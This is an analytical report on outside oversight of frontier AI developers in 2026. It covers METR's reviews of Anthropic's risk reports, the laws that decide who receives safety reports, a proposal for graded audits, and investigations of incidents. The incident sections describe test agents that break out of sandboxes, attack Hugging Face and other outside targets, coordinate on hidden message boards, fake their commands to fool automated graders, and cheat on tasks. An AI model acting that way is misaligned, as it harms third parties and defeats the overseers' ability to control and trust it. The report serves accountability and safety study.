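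In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, despite the company's planned revisions. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" too, but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. It also disclosed that a fault in its filters for chemical and biological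 requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised an earlier risk rating as a result.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an unusually detailed example of a developer combining its evidence into one argument. It makes eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is expected to do little harm.
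3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and present in all situations is very unlikely.
4. Unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is expected to do little harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered enough threat models.
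8. The risk that somebody has deliberately engineered misalignment into a model is low.

Four kinds of evidence support claim 3: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and Anthropic's alignment tests. Claim 6 is a backup in case claim 3 is false.

The two defences are not independent. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 3% chance of severe hidden misalignment and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards would work 60% of the time. If the defences were independent, the chance of an unprevented catastrophe would be at most 1.2%. But a misaligned model that had passed all of Anthropic's alignment tests would probably be unusually good at concealment, and might defeat the safeguards more often than the average misaligned model. If safeguards stopped such a model only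 20% of the time, the upper bound would double to 2.4%.

Anthropic lists related weaknesses among the limitations of its argument. Evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and the models' covert capabilities may be stronger. Either mistake could undermine several of the eight claims at once. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may help find errors in the reasoning, but it is poor evidence of independence because the models being assessed are Claude models.

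In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that risk was low.

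Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it did neither, and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's check before publication. Their agreement is still modest evidence, because reviewers who read only the developer's account can find a bad inference or an overlooked threat but would have trouble noticing a monitoring failure that the developer missed or left out.

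### Low risk and a crossed threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but disagreed about what Anthropic's policy required. METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

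Anthropic sets this threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. Whether the models had crossed the threshold therefore affects when those precautions are due, even if nobody thinks catastrophe was likely in July.

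The disagreement is partly about how to treat an estimate close to the threshold. In the private version of its report, Anthropic put the acceleration just below two. If the best estimate were 1.9, with a standard error of 0.3 and normally distributed errors, there would be a 37% chance that the true figure was above two. A company that asks whether its best estimate exceeds the threshold would answer no, but one that wants early warning might act on a 37% chance, particularly if the precautions take months to prepare.

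The developer would have less room to choose if its policy stated how certain it has to be that it has crossed a threshold before it must act. For example, it could promise to act once the probability reaches 20%. Reviewers could then argue about the probability without also arguing about what the threshold means. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since the previous Risk Report, so readers comparing the two reports have to check the definitions as well as the results.

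METR could question Anthropic's conclusion partly because it had much better access than in October. It wrote the review alongside its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using the same internal data. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions about the speed of research matched his own.

### Can METR hold Anthropic to account?

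Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. In Gyges's view, a financial auditor with comparable ties would have to withdraw.

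The argument about authority is hard to dispute, because METR can publish a disagreement but can't make Anthropic adopt a precaution or delay a release. If Anthropic ended the relationship, METR would lose its access to unreleased models, and no law would require the company to restore it.

METR's reviews are mixed evidence of its independence from Anthropic. METR published criticisms in May and November, the second about a threshold with practical consequences. But in May, October and November it also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low, which may be because the risk really was low. A better test would be a case in which METR thought a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic wanted to release it, but neither has reported one.

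### Who receives reports by law

METR's work depends on invitations, whereas some public bodies receive safety information because the law or a formal commitment requires it.

| Measure | What the developer must do | Who receives the results | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Evaluate models that pose systemic risk, including with adversarial tests; signatories of the Code must also use outside evaluators unless an exemption applies | The EU's AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
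| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; summarise assessments of catastrophic risk for new models | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for risks from internal use | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents | The public and a state oversight office | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No recipient with legal powers to enforce it | Signed September 2026 |

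The AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest to having a complete set of reports. A developer that signs the Code must give the Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The Model Report contains the developer's risk assessment and any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A developer that used no outside evaluator must justify that. The Office normally receives the Model Report unredacted.

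The Office could therefore compare reports in ways that an outside reader of system cards can't. If two evaluators had each called a risk acceptable on an assumption that the other's tests contradicted, the Office could notice this and ask the developer about it. It could also compare how several developers interpreted similar results. If the developer's information is insufficient, the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

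However, the Office does not have to publish a combined judgement, so the public may never learn what it concluded. Also, a company only has to deliver a Model Report if it places the model on the market, and it could use a powerful model internally for months before that. METR's findings about rogue deployments concern this period of internal use.

California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to use any, so a developer can meet this part of the law by truthfully saying it used none.

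The law's strength also depends on what each company writes in its framework. Anthropic has both a "frontier compliance framework" and a Responsible Scaling Policy. In criticisms listed by thezvi, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. The state can't enforce a company's strictest promises if they are outside the document the law requires it to follow.

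New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. It will come into force on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident after determining that one occurred. The state could use these reports to check earlier test results against later events, but they arrive too late to inform the original decision to release the model.

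Illinois SB 315 brings in outside auditors, but how much this helps will depend on what they have to check. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass. If they also have to judge whether the evidence supports the company's claims about risk, the law would require the kind of review that METR did by invitation for Anthropic's Risk Reports.

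A federal law could displace these state duties. Anthropic drafted a bill, leaked in autumn 2026, that would have preempted significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than an existing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which has no legal force, on 29 September 2026. Its three main elements are internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The administration had been encouraging AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development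 amid slowdown calls*.

An external auditor under the accord could see more than a state official who receives only a published summary, so the accord could produce better evidence about companies that cooperate. But a company that limited the auditor's access or ignored its findings would break no law, so the accord could give the public little protection if a company didn't cooperate. By contrast, a California developer that failed to publish a required summary could face a civil penalty.

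### A proposal for graded audits

Outside auditors need a way to tell readers how thoroughly they checked. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the proposal.

The levels measure how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the model is. At AAL-1, which matches current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and assess risks across the company. At AAL-4, the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading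 developers.

METR's pilot had some features of AAL-2, since it covered whole companies and used non-public evidence. It was narrower in scope than the audits in the proposal, which would cover four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse
- unintended behaviour by the system
- theft of models or data
- wider social harms, such as addiction to AI

Each audit finding would also state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically when one of them changed. For example, a conclusion that assumed a model can't plan without written reasoning would lapse if new evidence showed that the model can. Such a rule would have made METR's findings on monitoring easier to use in the autumn. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and use automated checks to detect changes to its products.

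Several objections concern the auditors' incentives. An auditor paid by the company may fear losing the contract after an adverse report. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and make people wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. Brundage and colleagues also want research into other ways of paying auditors. These rules would meet some of Gyges's criticisms, but social ties would be harder to regulate in a field where many experts know one another. Some of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that could become auditors, including METR, Apollo and Transluce.

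Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits could also turn into box-ticking. A company might pass every item on a checklist that predates its newest risks. To guard against this, they suggest an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The new body would need people who understand frontier AI well enough to notice a poor audit, but auditors and developers want to hire the same people.

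A related difficulty is that the proposal needs many more auditors quickly, without a fall in quality. Brundage and colleagues propose creating demand through government purchasing rules and insurance. An insurer that has to pay for an AI company's failures has a reason to want an accurate audit, even if the company would prefer a lenient one. That incentive is weaker for catastrophes, where the damage could far exceed what any insurer could pay.

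Readers could also mistake a high assurance level for a good safety record. The level indicates how strongly an audit supports its conclusions, so an AAL-2 audit that finds serious faults gives stronger evidence that a company is unsafe than an AAL-1 audit would. A company that advertised its level without the auditor's conclusions could mislead customers. The proposal asks auditors to publish the scope, level, reasoning and conclusions together. It would let them give the full report to the board and, in some cases, regulators, and give the public a summary.

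The proposal does not specify who would combine the findings of several audits. Individual audits could still specialise, and Brundage and colleagues expect the field as a whole to cover everything. An auditor of auditors would check the quality of each audit, but would not necessarily combine the findings about one company. A company's board could combine them if it received every full report, although its members answer to the company's owners. A regulator would be more independent and could use its legal powers to ask for missing evidence, but it would need enough specialists to read the reports before the next model came out.

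## What the incidents of 2026 showed about earlier evaluations

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a public set of hacking challenges, and had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got online through a software service they shared, used login credentials that other people had left exposed, and copied private data and code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

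*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that an internal research model powered about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the internal model was similar in scale to Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model. Only a small number of staff used it, so outside evaluators probably had no chance to test it. Both models ran without the filters that block hacking in OpenAI's products, as is usual in capability tests.

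### What evaluators had published before the intrusion

The closest models that outsiders had tested were Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The table lists relevant findings on them and on frontier agents in general. METR's Frontier Risk Report is dated 19 May, and its evaluation of Sol is dated 26 June.

| Timing | Published | Evaluator | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | By June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 passed 93% of 15 simulated network attacks, with 16 attempts at each |
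| Before | By June 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.5 sometimes completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company |
| Before | By June 2026 | Apollo | GPT-5.5 did not underperform on purpose, but often seemed to recognise tests |
| Before | 19 May | METR | Agents often overstepped limits or deceived people to complete hard tasks; a small rogue deployment was plausible |
| Before | 26 June | METR | Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same harness |
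| After | 4 August | UK AISI | Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during cyber tests |
| After | September | OpenAI | Sol attacked off-limits targets in 55.4% of runs of one test |
| After | September | Apollo | Sol falsified data in 36% of runs of one simulated research task |

The most specific warning was METR's result on Sol, which it published 12 days before OpenAI's agents got online on 8 July. METR had given a broader warning in its May report. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary of that report, counts 44 incidents at the companies METR studied, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception.

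The September findings were not warnings of the July incident. Of these findings, OpenAI's result on off-limits targets is the closest to what happened in July, but the company says it built its test for attacks on surrounding infrastructure only after the incident.

### Warning signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI had more specific evidence that it had not published. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

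OpenAI's account starts on 8 May, when an agent in training could not open the files its task required and tried to break out to get them. Four days later, another agent left a note asking for a missing file, and other agents soon began leaving notes too. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access around that time.

On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July, and investigators found the next day that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI blocked the flaw the agents had used and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents found another way out within a day or two.

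The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board in early July or understand why the communication mattered. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. An outside reader could not have learned this from any combination of published reports.

### The two reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published a joint report the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the two reports' lengths as 37 and 91 pages.

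| Point | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own systems, staff and training records, with help from advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike | Three investigators at OpenAI for six days; data on request; conversations with nine researchers |
| Main evidence | Security records and a review of millions of past training and test runs | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and the contents of the main message board |
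| Period | May to July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Subject | The intrusion, its causes in training, the company's response and planned fixes | The agents' behaviour, reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment |
| Motive | To find solutions to the test tasks | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |
| Tampering with records | No attempt it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contained some faked actions |

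The joint report gives the better account of how the agents cooperated. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent judged the plan malicious and refused, according to a passage quoted by a reader of the copy on the forum LessWrong.

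Both reports trace the trouble to tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board.

The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to cheat with. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the secret string that each task required, so they had little need to look for solutions. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. They hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

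The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the string they already had.

Wijk and colleagues have the stronger evidence on motive because they traced individual messages back to the reasoning of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI's explanation may still be right for some agents, since its report covers other runs too. The motive matters for prevention because a developer that believes agents are only seeking answers might protect the answer keys but leave information about grading exposed.

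The two accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All of these cases were small tests of the technique. OpenAI may have meant that no agent deceived a grader, or may have been referring to different logs. Both reports found that the agents were trying to fool automated graders, with little or no sign that they were trying to fool people.

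Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it would be if the investigators had worked independently. OpenAI supplied the transcripts to METR and Redwood and used their investigation to inform its own report. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. They also could not query the internal model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

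The length of the investigation also affected the results. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, for which it provided about 285 selected transcripts. It invited the investigators back twice and added 1,196 transcripts on the final visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators substantially revised their report as a result. A report based only on the first visit would have covered far fewer of the agents.

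The three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, because they often ran to millions of tokens each. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. One did not make clear that an agent had deceptively given a malicious code change a harmless description. The investigators did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out.

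OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. A commenter on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents.

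The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a broader inquiry that METR had proposed in July, which would also examine whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances, which training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would work. The joint report covers none of these questions. OpenAI's own analysis of the causes in training found that cheating, probing of off-limits systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all increased during training runs that contributed to the internal model. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for such behaviour. No outsider has published a check of that analysis.

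### Why the evaluations did not predict the attack

One explanation is that no test covered the hazard. This is largely true of the external tests of individual models. Evaluators rarely tested groups of agents, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, some of which ran for days.

Scale matters because a rare action by one agent can change what all the others do. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. An evaluator who ran 500 agents separately would have about a 5% chance of seeing this. In a launch of 20,000 agents, there is about an 86% chance that at least one would start a board, which the others could then find and join.

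However, METR's Frontier Risk Report had considered the general hazard of rogue deployments inside AI companies. METR had found the agents' poor grasp of strategy somewhat reassuring. The message board partly made up for this weakness, because one agent handed out hundreds of assignments and others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent probably could not have, even if it had run for a very long time.

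Another explanation is that the signs were in separate reports that nobody combined. A reader in late June could have put Sol's cheating together with GPT-5.5's hacking scores and expected that an agent stuck on a hacking task might attack the test itself. That would have been a good reason to strengthen the test environment, but the reader still would not have known that hundreds of agents would cooperate or that they would attack another company.

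The second explanation fits OpenAI's own staff much better. By 7 July, different teams at the company had seen agents build a message board, reach the internet and take over the shared service. Agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, although it is unclear whether anyone noticed at the time. Someone who had put these observations together would have had strong reasons not to restart the tests so soon.

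Outside evaluators probably failed to predict the Hugging Face attack mainly because they had not tested the relevant model or conditions. OpenAI failed to stop it mainly because it did not connect what its staff had seen. One of the three outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which she wrote in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence. All three investigators worked for METR or with it, so her surprise suggests that METR's earlier findings had not made an attack like this seem likely even to people who knew those findings well.

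A single incident cannot show how reliable such warnings are. Most agents that cheat on a test do not go on to attack a company, so a developer that stopped work at every sign of cheating would have many false alarms. The Hugging Face case is not enough to estimate how many. The case also cannot show which cause was essential, because the impossible tasks, the persistent model and the message board were all present together. Identifying the essential cause would require rerunning the tests with each one removed in turn.

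### UK AISI's tests on the live internet

UK AISI's cyber tests provide evidence from another developer's models. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. They occurred in 10 of its 122 runs, or about 8%. Dividing 19 by 122 would give a misleading 16%, because some runs contained several actions.

Most of the cases involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 35%. If the 43 runs are part of the 122, other models took such actions in 1 of the remaining 79. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, but the models may have had different tasks or instructions.

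The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, as it routinely did at the time but no longer does, and the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's general releases were off. The results show that Mythos 5 would sometimes act against outsiders when it had a hard hacking task and an open connection, but not whether it would have broken out of a sealed environment, as OpenAI's agents did, or how often a customer using a model with safeguards would see such behaviour.

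The institute's results also make it harder to attribute the July attack entirely to conditions at OpenAI, because models from two developers went outside their assigned tasks in environments built by different organisations. Wijk and colleagues cite UK AISI's account of its incidents as evidence that agents from other companies have also used improvised message boards.

METR also checked its own past evaluations, and said in a security update on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties (METR, 2026). An initial scan can miss cases, as Anthropic found with its own transcripts.

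Anthropic has since developed Siren, a test for this kind of behaviour, and published it on 24 November. It gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weak sandbox, with something useful just outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that, across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked or went outside the sandbox, or tried to, 21% to 32% of the time. The rate fell to about 2% or less when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules.

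OpenAI found a similar effect in preliminary experiments, where using the instructions and harness from its products cut attacks on surrounding infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But clear rules may not be enough when a task is impossible. The ExploitGym instructions required agents to use only the specified flaw, and the agents in July worked hard to get around that rule.

### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

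Anthropic has also asked METR to investigate the break-ins by Claude models during tests in the contractor Irregular's environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth case to the three the company had disclosed in July. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and Anthropic found them only in August while gathering material for METR.

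The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This discovery affects how far readers can rely on an earlier review of Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Nobody knew about the January break-in at the time. The break-in shows that a lack of known incidents can be weak evidence when nobody has searched the records thoroughly. It does not prove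 METR's conclusion wrong, because it happened in a test and was far from a catastrophe.

Anthropic identified two problems across its four incidents: Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards. Readers could not have learned from those cards that the tendencies were strong enough for Claude to break into a real organisation's systems.

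METR's agreement gives it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. METR can therefore examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, which was outside the scope of its work on the Hugging Face attack. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

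METR does not appear to have published any findings from the inquiry by late November. Its list of work as of 20 November includes no report on the incidents. In the meantime, it published two other assessments of Anthropic, the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues and the November study of AI research. The review was not part of the inquiry, and The Indian Express notes that the study was also separate.
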